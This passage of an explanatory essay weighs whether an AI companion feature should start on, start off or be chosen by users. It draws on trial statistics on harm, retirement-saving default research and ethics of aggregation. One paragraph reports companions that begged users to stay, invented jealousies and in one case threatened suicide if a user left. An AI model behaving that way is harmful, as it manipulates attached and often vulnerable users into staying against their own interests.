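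Wu and colleagues also applied their method to right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the artery leading to the lungs. Of the 5,735 critically ill patients in the data, 38% had the procedure. After adjusting for 72 patient characteristics, the researchers estimated that it raised the 30-day death rate by 5.5 percentage points. They put the fraction of patients harmed between 7.4% and 29.0%. The upper figure fell to 20.7% when they assumed that patients' outcomes with and without the procedure were not negatively correlated. But doctors had chosen who got the procedure, so even the lower figure depends on the 72 characteristics capturing every important difference between the patients.

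Assuming that patients' outcomes with and without treatment are not too highly correlated can also raise the lower bound on harm. Suppose a treatment doubles survival from 25% to 50%. The basic formulas allow for the possibility that it kills no one, but Wu and colleagues show that this requires a correlation of at least 0.58. If the correlation is lower, the treatment must kill some patients who would have survived without it, despite its large average benefit.

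The correlation is less clearly positive for AI companions than for most medical treatments. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) describes two extremes. In one, anyone who would do better than another person without the treatment would also do at least as well as that person with it, which is plausible when a shared trait, such as initial severity, drives both outcomes. In the other, the order reverses, which is plausible when the two options suit opposite kinds of people. A companion that comforted people without friends but drew sociable people away from theirs would be closer to the second extreme. Assuming a positive correlation makes the limits look reassuring, but that assumption is least safe in cases like this, which worry a company most.

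Some statisticians doubt that the fraction harmed should guide decisions. If a treatment saves five patients and kills four others, a rule that gives extra weight to the four might reject it, and one more patient would die than if it were used. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) argues that rules based on unobservable individual harm generally lead to more deaths than rules based on observable outcomes. A later reply, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024), concludes that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial cases. For companion mode, the limits are useful mainly as a reason to look for the groups where harm occurs.

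### Medicine's other tools

One common check compares the spread of results in a trial's treatment and control groups. If a drug helped everyone equally, the scores would shift but their spread would stay the same. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020) compared the spreads in 169 trials with 58,687 patients. The standard deviation on antidepressants was 1.01 times that on placebo (95% interval 1.00 to 1.02), as one would expect if the drugs had nearly the same effect on everyone.

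However, the drug's effect can vary between patients without changing the spread if those who would improve most on placebo gain least from the drug. Volkmann and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of exactly 1 when individual effects have a standard deviation of 6.5 points and a correlation of about −0.42 with the placebo response. That standard deviation is over three times the average effect of about 2 points. The researchers think so much variation is unlikely. But some negative correlation is natural, because a patient who recovers on placebo has little left to gain.

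Small choices in the analysis can reverse the conclusion. Volkmann and colleagues report that earlier teams using the same dataset found no sign of varying effects when they compared the spreads directly, but found one when they first divided each spread by the average improvement. *Understanding variability* describes a similar reversal for antipsychotic drugs. An analysis of 17,202 people found less variation on the drugs than on placebo. A second analysis of the same people found more variation on the drugs, after the researchers stopped assuming that drug and placebo effects are positively correlated and used evidence that they are negatively correlated.

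The method is also weak at detecting harm to a small minority. In the original example of 950 users who gain and 50 who lose, the effects have a standard deviation of about 3.5 units. If users' well-being already varied with a standard deviation of 20 units, and the effects were unrelated to that variation, the feature would raise that standard deviation by only 1.5%, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a trial with 1,000 people in each arm.

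Subgroup tests can detect harm more directly by testing whether an effect changes sign between groups. This is harder to show than a difference in the effect's size. With the rates given above for isolated users and everyone else, a trial of 2,000 users would have about a 91% chance of showing that the effects differ at the usual 5% significance level, but only about a 56% chance of showing both that the feature harms isolated users and that it helps the others. Testing many traits also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 unrelated traits and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

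The PATH Statement, a set of recommendations that a panel of medical researchers published in 2020, suggests a way to avoid testing so many traits separately. Researchers combine several traits into a single prediction of how likely each patient is to have a bad outcome without treatment, then compare the treatment's effects in low-risk and high-risk patients. This would work well in the companion example, because isolated users start with a much higher risk (20% against 7.5%). It would probably miss harm to a group of contented, sociable users whom the companion gradually drew away from their friends, because their predicted risk would have been low.

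All these methods compare groups of people. An n-of-1 trial instead switches a treatment on and off repeatedly for one person, in random order, and compares that person's periods with and without it. Daza (2026) explains in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* that this kind of trial estimates the average effect across one person's periods, whereas an ordinary trial estimates an average across people. It comes closest to measuring an individual's response, but only if the effect recurs each time the treatment is switched on and wears off after it is switched off.

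Daza's example is an experiment on how sleep deprivation affects blood sugar. Two people took part, but only one provided enough data. The experiment had eight periods of three days each. In the deprivation periods, the participant slept no more than four hours on the first night, then at least six on each of the next two to recover. In the first analysis, deprivation raised blood sugar slightly (p = 0.023), but the effect disappeared after the researchers adjusted the model (p = 0.66). Sleep deprivation acts fast, yet its effect was still in doubt after eight periods. A slow change in someone's friendships would be much harder to measure.

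### Two readings of the antidepressant trials

Antidepressants are a good test of these methods because researchers have data from many patients and still disagree. Between 1979 and 2016, drug companies submitted 232 placebo-controlled trials with 73,388 participants to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On average, the drugs beat placebo by 1.75 points on a depression scale from 0 to 52. This average could mean that nearly everyone benefits slightly or that a few people benefit a great deal.

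The first researchers to pool these data favoured the second explanation. They fitted a mixture model, which treats the results as a blend of several bell curves and estimates how many there are. Three curves fitted best, and the drug and placebo groups differed only in how many people belonged to each curve.

| Type of improvement | Average improvement (points) | On placebo | On drug |
|---|---|---|---|
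| Large | 16.0 | 9.6% | 24.5% |
| Non-specific | 8.9 | 68.9% | 63.3% |
| Minimal | 1.7 | 21.5% | 12.2% |

They concluded that the drugs give about 15% of patients a substantial benefit beyond placebo.

In *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle (2023) suspected that the three groups might be a statistical artefact. They reanalysed the data for the 57,313 participants with more severe depression, ranking people by improvement within the drug and placebo groups and comparing those at the same rank. The drug group did better at all 19 ranks examined, by about 3 to 14 percentage points. At the 55th percentile, symptoms fell by 52.0% on the drugs and 38.5% on placebo. At the 95th percentile, they fell by 91.3% and 88.5%.

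Comparing groups this way requires no special assumptions, but drawing conclusions about individuals does. Meyerson and colleagues assumed "rank similarity", meaning roughly that a patient at the 55th percentile on the drug would also have been at the 55th percentile on placebo. If that is right, nearly every patient with severe depression may benefit at least slightly, and those who would improve moderately on placebo benefit most.

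Both explanations fit because a trial shows the overall pattern of results in each arm but not how any patient would have done in the other arm. If 1,000 patients had the placebo results in the table, moving 93 of them from minimal to large improvement and 56 from non-specific to large would produce the drug results and leave the other 851 unaffected. The average gain across all 1,000 would be about 1.7 points, very close to the observed difference. But ranking the same patients by improvement and moving most of them up slightly can produce exactly the same drug results.

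The drug could also have harmed some patients without changing either pattern. If it had moved another 50 patients from large to minimal improvement and 50 others from minimal to large, the table would look the same, even though the drug had deprived 50 people of a large improvement.

The three bell curves describe how much people improved for any reason, including natural recovery. All three also appear in the placebo group, so they don't show that the response to the drug itself has several peaks. Similarly, if a company found one cluster of happy users and another of unhappy users, those clusters might have existed before anyone switched on the feature.

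Meyerson and colleagues could test rank similarity against only one trait, how severe a patient's depression was at the start. The assumption passed when they measured improvement as a percentage (p > 0.99) but failed when they measured it in points (p = 0.003), although the violation was small. If rank similarity is wrong, their method will tend to understate how much effects vary. They suggest the truth may lie between the two analyses.

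A third analysis, *Impact of chosen cutoff on response rate differences* (Lisinski, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2022), covered 7,909 patients in trials of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. Whether the cutoff for response was at least a 20% fall in symptoms, at least a 60% fall or something in between, about 10 to 13 percentage points more patients met it on the drugs than on placebo. This would be expected if the drugs improved most patients' results, but a suitable mixture of strong responders and unaffected patients could produce much the same pattern.

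Fewer patients got worse on SSRIs (8.8%) than on placebo (12.4%), but the drugs may still have made some patients worse. The formulas for a yes/no outcome put the fraction harmed anywhere from 0 to 8.8%. If harm includes any shortfall, however slight, from what a patient would have achieved on placebo, the formula for scores gives an upper limit of about 87%. In that far-fetched case, 13% of patients would gain a great deal and everyone else would lose a little. Ruling it out takes medical knowledge beyond the trial results.

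### Trials an AI company could run

An AI company with millions of users can enrol far more people in a trial than most medical researchers can. It could randomly give companion mode to some new users and withhold it from others. Before the trial, it would decide which serious outcomes to count and record a few likely predictors of harm, such as isolation and past depression. It would then calculate the limits on the fraction harmed within each group. If isolated users made up 2% of participants instead of 20%, the company would need 20,000 people instead of 2,000 to measure the effect on them with the same precision.

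For effects that appear and fade quickly, the company could also run on-off trials. For example, it could switch affectionate late-night messages on for some evenings and off for others to see whether they keep a particular user awake. A related method, the micro-randomised trial, randomises whether to take a small action, such as suggesting an end to a long session, each time an occasion for it arises. As Daza explains, this estimates the average effect across all participants at such moments, so it can help improve a feature's design but doesn't show how any one user responds.

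Switching a whole companion on and off would be much less informative. *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (2026) limits n-of-1 trials to chronic conditions such as asthma and chronic pain, where the problem persists and researchers can compare treatments repeatedly. A trial of a companion would be vulnerable to all three problems that *Personalized Oncology* (2025) says can spoil n-of-1 trials: effects may carry over from one period to the next, an earlier outcome may influence a later one, and the condition may change over time regardless of treatment.

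Suppose a user spends 10 hours a week with friends, each month with companion mode on reduces this by an hour, and the lost contact doesn't return when the mode is off. In a four-month trial that alternates on, off, on, off, the weekly hours would be 9, 9, 8 and 8. The average is 8.5 both with the mode on and with it off, so the trial would show no effect on someone who had lost two hours a week with friends.

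Attachment would distort the results in the companion's favour. If a user misses the companion during the months without it, their mood will be lower in those months, and the feature will appear to make them happier. Confidence gained by practising conversations might also carry over into those months, which would make the feature look less useful than it was. Clearing the model's memory between periods would remove only part of the carry-over, since the user would still remember what they had confided. A longer break might help with grief, but it can't be relied on to restore a friendship.

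A staggered start would avoid most of these problems. Daza notes that when an effect can't be reversed, such as learning a skill, researchers often switch only once, from no treatment to treatment. A company could follow all participants for a few weeks without companion mode and then randomly choose when each one receives it. Each user's earlier weeks would provide a personal baseline, and the users still waiting would show what was changing anyway, such as loneliness over the winter. To detect slow harm, the company would have to keep some users waiting for as long as the harm takes to appear, which could be a year or more.

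## Should the feature start on, start off, or be put to the user?

Until results from a long trial are available, the company still has to decide whether to start companion mode on for new users, start it off, make each of them choose, or withdraw the feature. Economists have studied the same kind of decision in American retirement saving, where a new employee may start inside or outside a savings plan. Under one rule from their work, the company would start companion mode on, because most users benefit and the others can opt out. The rule fails if the users harmed by companion mode don't notice the harm.

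### Why people stay with a default

A 401(k) is a retirement account that employees pay into from their salary through their employer. Under automatic enrolment, they pay in unless they opt out. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2005) describes three firms where more than 85% of automatically enrolled employees took part. When employees at these firms had to opt in, 26% to 43% had joined after six months, and 57% to 69% after three years. US law now requires most 401(k) plans set up after 2022 to enrol employees automatically, according to *Automatic Enrollment with a 12 Percent Default Contribution Rate* (2023).

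People keep defaults partly because changing a setting takes time and comparing the alternatives takes thought. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes letting employees join a retirement savings plan by signing a prepaid postcard with the contribution rate and investments already filled in. The postcard and a similar web form raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points.

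People also delay because they expect to have more time next week, and next week they expect the same again. Economists call this present bias, the tendency to give immediate effort too much weight compared with later effort. Forgetting seems to matter less. Researchers sent a survey to 1,503 employees who had not joined their savings plan, asking how much they should be saving and when they planned to enrol. Over the next four months, 3.3% of those who answered joined, compared with 3.7% of those who did not answer. Only 123 people answered, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that thinking about the plan was enough to make people join.

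People can also take a default as advice. After one company began enrolling new employees automatically, other employees moved their investments towards the default fund. They did not move their contribution rates towards the default rate, perhaps because they felt more confident about how much to save than about where to invest. In laboratory experiments by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2022), people were more likely to follow a default than to accept equally informative advice. How readily they followed a default depended partly on how closely their interests matched those of the person who set it.

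A user who finds companion mode already on may therefore infer that the company considers it good for most people, though a company can have other reasons for turning a feature on. *Imposing AI* (2025) gives the example of Strava, an exercise-tracking app that added AI comments on users' activities without a way to turn them off. The economic models below mostly assume that whoever sets the default wants what is best for the people who receive it.

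### A company that made employees choose

Carroll and colleagues studied a large financial firm that had, almost by accident, required its employees to make an active choice. Until November 1997, new full-time employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. Only 5% failed to return it. The firm left them out of the plan, but did not advertise that it would.

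The firm then replaced the paper form with a telephone system. New employees received a number to call if they wanted to join, and stayed out if they did nothing. The firm made the change for administrative convenience, but it replaced an active choice with an opt-in default. The researchers compared 2,231 employees hired in the first seven months of 1997 with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998.

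Three months into the job, 69% of the 1997 group had joined the plan, compared with 41% of the 1998 group. This gap of 28 percentage points shrank to 17 after two years and 5 after three and a half. The 1998 group took 30 months to reach the enrolment level that the 1997 group had reached in three. Many of the employees who joined late had apparently been willing to join from the start.

This was not a randomised trial, and the firm changed other things at the same time. It began to allow loans from the accounts, which should have made the plan more attractive in 1998 and so hidden part of the effect of active choice. It also abandoned paper forms, and Carroll and colleagues could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of requiring an answer. In 1997, employees expected that if they declined, they would have to wait until January for another chance. This may have hurried some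 into joining, but Carroll and colleagues could largely rule it out as the only explanation, because the gap would then have disappeared within a year.

The deadline does not seem to have made people choose carelessly. The 1997 employees soon settled on contribution rates close to those that similar employees in the 1998 group reached after 30 months, and their choices varied no more than that group's did. They probably knew roughly what they wanted. In an earlier survey, workers put their ideal saving rate at 14% of income on average, close to what many financial experts recommend.

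### When a worse default is better

A worse default can leave a procrastinator better off by prompting them to act sooner. In Choi and colleagues' model, changing a saving rate costs an employee the equivalent of 10% of a fortnight's pay in nine fortnights out of ten, when they are busy, and nothing in the tenth. Someone without present bias would change the rate immediately if the default cost them more than 1% of their pay each fortnight. But the researchers assume that people count future costs at only two-thirds of their value and wrongly expect to be more patient next time, so they act immediately only if the default costs them more than 6%.

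An employee who loses 5% of their pay each fortnight under the default therefore waits for a free moment to change it, and on average loses 45% of a fortnight's pay before one comes. An employee who loses 7% acts at once, at an average cost of 9% of a fortnight's pay. The 7% default is worse while it lasts, but it prompts people to leave it.

This is why an employer might choose an extreme default. Choi and colleagues estimated the best default for four companies. At two, it was near the average of the employees' ideal saving rates, but at the other two it was 0% and 15%. Besides procrastination, such results can also arise when the most common ideal rate is itself extreme, because an extreme default then suits the largest group of employees.

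Carroll and colleagues use a similar model to compare defaults with active choice. It has four main parts:

- Each employee has an ideal saving rate, *s*, which the employee knows and the employer does not.
- Until the employee changes the default rate, *d*, they lose L = κ(s − d)² in each period, where κ sets how quickly the loss grows with distance from the ideal.
- Changing the rate has a cost, *c*, that varies randomly, so waiting for a convenient time can be sensible.
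- Present bias, β, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no bias.

The employee acts as soon as the cost falls below a cutoff, *c\**. Their expected total loss is then:

φ = E(c | c < c\*) + L × P(c > c\*) / P(c < c\*)

The first term is the average effort of making the change, and the second is the loss while people wait to make it. Present bias lowers the cutoff, so people wait longer than is good for them. An active choice removes the waiting, but everyone must make the effort to choose immediately, even at a bad time.

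The researchers then find the policy with the smallest total loss. They leave out the extra weight that present bias gives to immediate costs, because they treat that extra weight as a mistake.

| Tendency to procrastinate | Similar needs | Widely different needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Active choice | Active choice |
| Moderate | Default in the middle | Active choice |
| Weak | Default in the middle | Default towards one end |

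A default near one end of the range of options pushes people whose preferences are far from it to switch quickly, while those whose preferences are close to it can wait for a convenient time. The model assumes people foresee their own procrastination. According to the working-paper version by Carroll and colleagues, the case for active choice is stronger if they don't.

This assumes that employees know what suits them better than their employer does. Carroll and colleagues think that assumption is reasonable for deciding how much to save, but not for choosing investments. Many people know little about investing and planners tend to choose better, so there they favour a well-chosen default.

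People's needs for companion mode differ widely, which favours asking each user to choose. But users making this choice are more like inexperienced investors, because they can know whether they enjoy affectionate conversations without knowing how a year of them will affect their friendships.

### The default that fewest people leave

In 2003, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed the simpler rule of choosing the default that the fewest people will opt out of. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov tested this rule in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (2015), under several explanations of why people stay with defaults. They concluded that it was a reasonable rule of thumb because, even when it was not the best policy, it produced only slightly less welfare than the best one.

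Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, explain why the rule works so widely by examining what happens as the effort of opting out becomes small. With a finely graded choice such as a saving rate, people who stay with the default avoid that effort but get something slightly different from their ideal. For people without present bias, this mismatch cancels a third of the benefit on average. With present bias, it cancels 1/(3β) of the benefit, where a lower β means stronger bias. That is half the benefit when β is two-thirds and all of it when β is one-third. If the bias is stronger still, the rule reverses, and the designer should get as many people as possible to choose for themselves.

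When there are only two options, the rule for choosing a default does not depend on present bias. If switching takes little effort compared with what is at stake, nearly everyone who would be better off switching does so. The main remaining burden is the effort of switching, so the better default is the one that requires less of it in total. With 950 users who gain and 50 who lose, companion mode should start on unless switching is more than 19 times as hard for the harmed users as for the others.

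The severity of the harm does not affect this answer, because in the model, anyone who stands to lose 15 units makes a small effort to avoid it. Carroll's and Choi's models lead to the same conclusion, since the people a default harms most are the quickest to leave it. If companion users behaved this way, turning the feature on by default would produce nearly 950 units of welfare.

Bernheim and Mueller Gastell also consider a designer who thinks people misjudge what is good for them. This is relevant to graded settings such as a chatbot's warmth. If users' preferred levels follow a bell curve and present bias is not too strong, the best default moves from the most popular level towards the one the designer favours, but by no more than one standard deviation. Beyond that, too few users keep the default for it to do much good. A company that believed users overrated warmth would therefore choose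 a default only somewhat cooler than the most popular level.

### When a choice does not reveal what is good for someone

People who stay with a default may be avoiding real trouble or making a mistake, and their behaviour doesn't show which. Goldin and Reck (2020) model this uncertainty in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*. In their model, people leave a default only if the gain exceeds a threshold, γ, but opting out reduces their welfare by only a share, π, of that threshold. π is 1 if opting out is as unpleasant as their behaviour suggests, and 0 if they never considered it.

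The best policy depends heavily on this share, π. An active choice is the best possible policy when π is low enough, because it gives people what they want with little real burden. It becomes the worst when π is high enough, because it forces people to take trouble they were right to avoid.

Goldin and Reck applied the model to one firm's 401(k) plan. Employees behaved as if opting out cost an average of $2,028 for someone on the median salary of $40,000. Active choice was the best policy if less than 8% of this apparent cost, or about $160 for the median employee, was real. Otherwise, the best policy was the default with the fewest opt-outs. Most people would probably fill in a form for less than $160, so active choice looks attractive for saving. Answering one question about companion mode would be even less trouble.

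But Goldin and Reck also allow for people who choose badly for themselves. They divide an option's effect into the part the chooser considers and the part they overlook. Suppose one of the 50 harmed users finds companion mode pleasant and feels 2 units better off, but loses 15 units overall. The overlooked part is then −17. If the company makes this person choose, they will say yes, even though they might never have turned the feature on otherwise. Such mistakes can make active choice a poor policy even when answering takes no time or effort. Active choice works best when people exaggerate the trouble of switching but judge the options well.

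### How companions differ from pensions

Companion users may not judge this option well. The 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues may indicate that unhappy people turn to chatbots for company more readily than others and then use them more heavily. If so, the people who opt in could include many of those at risk, although low well-being alone does not mean that a companion will make someone worse.

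Trust may also influence who opts in. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), 148 students ranked an ordinary chatbot, a coach and a warm "friend" as sources of advice on a personal problem. Students who trusted AI more tended to prefer the friend, while those who trusted it less preferred the ordinary chatbot. The students only imagined the conversation, and the study does not show whether those who preferred the friend would have benefited from it. If trust decides who turns on companion mode, an opt-in default will protect sceptics, who may not be the people who need protection.

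The economic models also assume that the default doesn't change what a person wants. This is reasonable for saving, since a month at the wrong rate barely changes an employee's ideal rate. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking model made participants more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Participants who were sadder about parting from the model also had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship, and this association was stronger for relationship-seeking models. The association doesn't show that the sadness caused the intentions, but it does suggest a problem with starting companion mode on, which is that users may decide to keep it partly because using it made them want it.

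Leaving a companion can also be harder than leaving a savings plan. In the models, the burden of opting out comes from paperwork and from thinking about the decision. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* documents companions that begged users to stay, invented quarrels and jealousies, and in one case threatened suicide if the user ended the relationship. This behavior makes leaving harder, probably most of all for the most attached users. The assumption that the burden of switching is small compared with the harm could then be false for the users who are harmed most.

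### Companion mode on, off or withdrawn

Suppose companion mode starts on and 10 of the 50 harmed users switch it off, while the other 950 users keep it. The 950 gain 950 units in total and the 40 remaining harmed users lose 600, for a net gain of 350 units.

Now suppose the feature starts off, and 60% of the 950 users it helps turn it on and keep it on, for a gain of 570 units. If 10% of the harmed users do the same, those five people lose 75 units and the total is 495. If half of them do, 25 people lose 375 units and the total is 195. Withdrawing the feature gives a total of 0.

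The two defaults tie when 570 − 750*h* = 350, where *h* is the share of harmed users who opt in. That share is about 29%, or roughly 15 of the 50. Starting the feature off is better only if fewer than that opt in. An opt-in default therefore protects people only if those at risk mostly stay out. If they opt in at a rate only slightly below everyone else's, such as 50% against 60%, the opt-in default does worse than starting the feature on.

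The result also depends on the other assumptions. If 10% of the harmed users opt in, at least 45% of the others must opt in for the off default to beat the on default's 350 units. If 40% of the harmed users turned the feature off instead of 20%, the on default's total would rise to 500, slightly more than the 495 from the better opt-in case. A company could estimate some of these shares by randomly assigning new users to one default or the other.

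These totals also count a unit of harm the same as a unit of benefit. When half of the harmed users opt in, the off default has the lower total but harms 25 people instead of 40, so a company that gave severe harm extra weight might still choose it. The off default has a higher total than withdrawing the feature unless more than 76% of the harmed users opt in.

### What an active choice would change

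If all users knew whether the feature would help or harm them, asking them to choose would produce the full 950 units, minus the small effort of answering. The off default produces only 570 units, even if every user it would harm leaves it off, because 380 people who would benefit never turn the feature on.

But the inertia that keeps those 380 people from opting in may also keep out some users the feature would harm. If 10% of the harmed users opt in, the net total is 495 units. Suppose an active choice brings in all 380 beneficiaries, adding 380 units. If it also brings in 26 more harmed users, who lose 390 units between them, the total falls to 485.

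Now suppose users don't know which group they belong to, so the same share of each group says yes. As before, a fifth of the harmed users who have the feature later switch it off. If everyone says yes, the total is 350 units, the same as with the on default. If 60% say yes, the total is 60% of that, or 210. With these numbers, an active choice here can't produce a higher total than the on default, because the feature reaches the same mix of users but fewer of them.

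The outcome is worse if the people at risk are the most eager to use the feature. If all 50 of them say yes and ten later leave, while 60% of the others say yes, the total is −30, and withdrawing the feature would have been better.

| Policy | Others who keep it on | Harmed users who keep it on | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts on | 950 | 40 | 350 |
| Starts off, 10% of harmed users opt in | 570 | 5 | 495 |
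| Starts off, half of harmed users opt in | 570 | 25 | 195 |
| Active choice, everyone knows their group | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Active choice, nobody knows, 60% say yes | 570 | 24 | 210 |
| Active choice, all harmed users say yes | 570 | 40 | −30 |
| Withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To separate the users who would benefit from those who would be harmed, a warning would need to help people recognise their own risk, for example by describing who tends to do badly. If the company told users only that companion mode harms one in 20, cautious people would decline and others would accept, but the cautious people are not necessarily the ones at risk. The company can write a more useful warning only if it has found a reliable predictor of harm. Otherwise it would have to change who opts in by some other means, such as friction.

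The company could also ask a narrower question during the conversation, when the answer is more useful. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) reports that most participants wanted little or no empathy when trying to get something done efficiently, but wanted various kinds of support with personal and emotional matters. It suggests that when a chatbot can't tell what kind of support a user wants, it should ask whether they want to be heard or advised. People can probably answer this much more accurately than a question about the next year of their life. But the answer only shows what they want from that conversation. A person could want comfort every evening while the habit gradually leaves them more isolated.

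Carroll and colleagues suggest that employers repeat the 401(k) question each year for employees who have not joined. Repeating the question about companion mode would let users draw on experience they did not have on the first day. But by then some may be attached to the companion, and those who most want to keep it may include people it has harmed.

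## How much should severe harm to a few count against benefit to many?

When harm and benefit counted equally and half of the harmed users opted in, turning companion mode on by default scored 350 units and leaving it off by default scored 195. If harm counts double, on by default scores 950 − 1,200 = −250 and off by default scores 570 − 750 = −180. Both totals are negative, so on this weighting the company should withdraw the feature.

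| Weight on harm | Starts on | Starts off, half of harmed opt in | Starts off, 10% of harmed opt in | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 195 | 495 | 0 |
| 2 | −250 | −180 | 420 | 0 |
| 8 | −3,850 | −2,430 | −30 | 0 |

The weight is separate from the severity of the harm. The loss of 15 units already measures how much worse a user's life goes, so doubling it adds a moral judgement.

How much that judgement matters depends on how many of the harmed users opt in. If half do, having the feature on by default is best up to a weight of about 1.6, and withdrawing it is best above that. If only 10% do, having it off by default is best at any weight from about 0.7 to 7.6, so people with quite different moral views could agree on that default.

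### Adding up gains and losses

Utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham have given harm a weight of one, counting it the same as a benefit of equal size. In *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), the philosopher Patrick Tomlin calls this position Pure Aggregation when it concerns whom to help. Someone can accept it without endorsing killing one person to save several, because they can add up people's claims to help and still think some ways of helping are wrong.

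The best argument for it is that every user's gain is real, and it's hard to explain why the 900th user's gain should matter less than the first's. It also matches what a user might want before knowing which group they belong to. A random user gains an average of 0.35 units if companion mode starts on. The average is lower under the other two policies if half of the harmed users opt in.

The hardest case is a very small benefit to a very large number of people. Tomlin imagines a choice between saving one person from death and sparing many others a mild headache. Under Pure Aggregation, preventing enough headaches is better than saving the life. By the same reasoning, enough slightly more pleasant evenings could outweigh a suicide that a companion caused.

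### Priority to the worst off

Priority to the worst off gives more weight to people whose lives are going badly, whatever the cause. It is easy to confuse with giving extra weight to losses. Derek Parfit gave the position its usual name, the Priority View. Tomlin quotes an account by Alex Voorhoeve that incorporates it, in which a person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would be to start with.

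The argument is that a small gain in welfare matters more to someone who has very little. One way to express this is to value each life at the square root of its welfare level. Suppose every user starts at level 50. With companion mode on, the 950 gain a total of 66.8 on this scale and the 40 lose a total of 46.2, so keeping the feature is still better. But if the 40 started at level 20, perhaps because they were already depressed, they would lose 89.4 and withdrawing the feature would be better. If instead the 950 started at 20 and the 40 at 50, the case for the feature would be stronger than when everyone starts at 50.

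A gamble that affects only one person is awkward for this position. Suppose a user at level 20 has a 95% chance of gaining 1 unit from the feature and a 5% chance of losing 15. Using it raises their expected welfare by 0.2 units, but under the square-root rule the company would still withhold it. The company would be denying the user something in their interest to protect a worse-off person, when that person is the same user after a bad outcome.

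### Refusing to trade grave harm for small gains

T. M. Scanlon asks whether a principle can be justified to each person it affects. One of the 40 could object to losing 15 units so that others can gain 1 each. No beneficiary has nearly as strong an objection to going without companion mode, and no one person gains the total of 950 units. The position's main attraction is that the company would need an answer it could give to the person it harmed.

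Most writers in this tradition still think the number of people affected sometimes matters. In a 1998 passage that Tomlin quotes, Scanlon allows many lesser harms to outweigh a greater one if each is serious enough to be "relevant" to it. Frances Kamm and Voorhoeve defend similar views. On such a view, enough cases of paralysis could outweigh one death, but no number of mild headaches could. The answer for companion mode therefore depends on whether a gain of 1 is relevant to a loss of 15. If it isn't, and the only options are to have the feature on by default or withdraw it, the company should withdraw it even if it helps 950 million people.

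Risk makes this much harder to apply. Before release, every user faces the same favourable odds, so the company can justify the feature to each of them, but perhaps not to the 40 afterwards. Building a road raises the same problem, because it will probably kill someone and saves most drivers only a few minutes. Barbara Fried (2015) concludes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many of the proposed alternatives to aggregation are aggregation under another name. Fried thinks the rest work only for "a handful of oddball cases", not for ordinary risky conduct. Scanlon (2025) still defends justifiability to others in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, but concedes that the original formulation has "some serious problems".

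Tomlin found another difficulty in cases where the people on each side have different amounts at stake. Suppose one person faces death, ten others face severe impairment, and the ten together have the stronger case. Now add equal numbers of people facing mild impairment to both sides. If relevance depends on the strongest competing claim, the mild impairments on the dying person's side count, because they compete with severe impairment, but those on the other side don't, because they compete with death. Adding enough people equally to both sides can therefore reverse the decision. Comparing every claim with the strongest one overall avoids this result, but Tomlin argues that it produces others just as hard to accept. Companion mode's real effects probably range from slight to grave, so a company would face the same problem.

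### Leaving the decision to informed adults

John Stuart Mill thought that adults should generally run their own lives, even when others believe they are choosing badly. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Cass Sunstein accepts part of this. He favours nudges, which steer people without removing options, and thinks people who reject one may well have good reasons. A company that took this position would describe the feature honestly and let each adult decide, rather than add up welfare across users. It would need a very strong reason to withdraw the feature.

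The argument is strongest where people want different things. For example, a user may knowingly give up some evenings with friends for an AI companion they love, and a company could count that as harm in its welfare score even though the user would not.

The argument from respect for choice is weakest for someone who enjoys the companion while it slowly isolates them. In The New York Review of Books, Sunstein argues against Mill that outsiders may know the probabilities better than the person choosing, and that unrealistic optimism leads people to skip sensible precautions. With companions, even outsiders can't yet tell a user much about their own risk, so the user's choice may not be well informed. Respect for choice also doesn't settle what the default should be, because some users will never make a choice.

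### Asymmetric paternalism

Colin Camerer, Samuel Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a compromise called asymmetric paternalism. It favours measures that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to everyone else. Russell Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, describes the objection it was meant to answer. A rule requiring airbags in every car helps some buyers but harms others who would have been better off spending the money on something else. Letting people decline the help is supposed to remove most of that harm.

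Automatic enrolment in a pension fits well, since an employee who doesn't want it only has to fill in a form. Starting companion mode off fits less well. If 10% of the harmed users opt in, it spares 35 people a total of 525 units of harm, but 380 others never turn the feature on and miss 380 units of benefit. That may be worth it, but the lost benefit is not small.

The off default leads the 380 to make a mistake too, because they lose the benefit of a feature they could turn on in a moment. Asymmetric paternalism works best when people err in only one direction. If 90% of the people who benefit turned the feature on, the loss would drop to 95 units, and with 10% of the harmed users opting in, the off default would be a good example of asymmetric paternalism.

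Changing the companion itself may fit better. Removing messages that beg users to stay would help people who are trying to leave, and would probably take very little away from contented users. For more dangerous products, some economists have moved towards stronger measures. Sunstein appears to count George Loewenstein, one of the five people who proposed asymmetric paternalism, among the defenders of coercive paternalism.

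### Causing harm and withholding a benefit

Statisticians have a version of this dispute, about whether harming a patient with a treatment is worse than failing to save one by withholding it. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, let the two count differently. If the treatment itself costs nothing, their rule is to treat when:

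τ ≥ ((l − g) / g) × h

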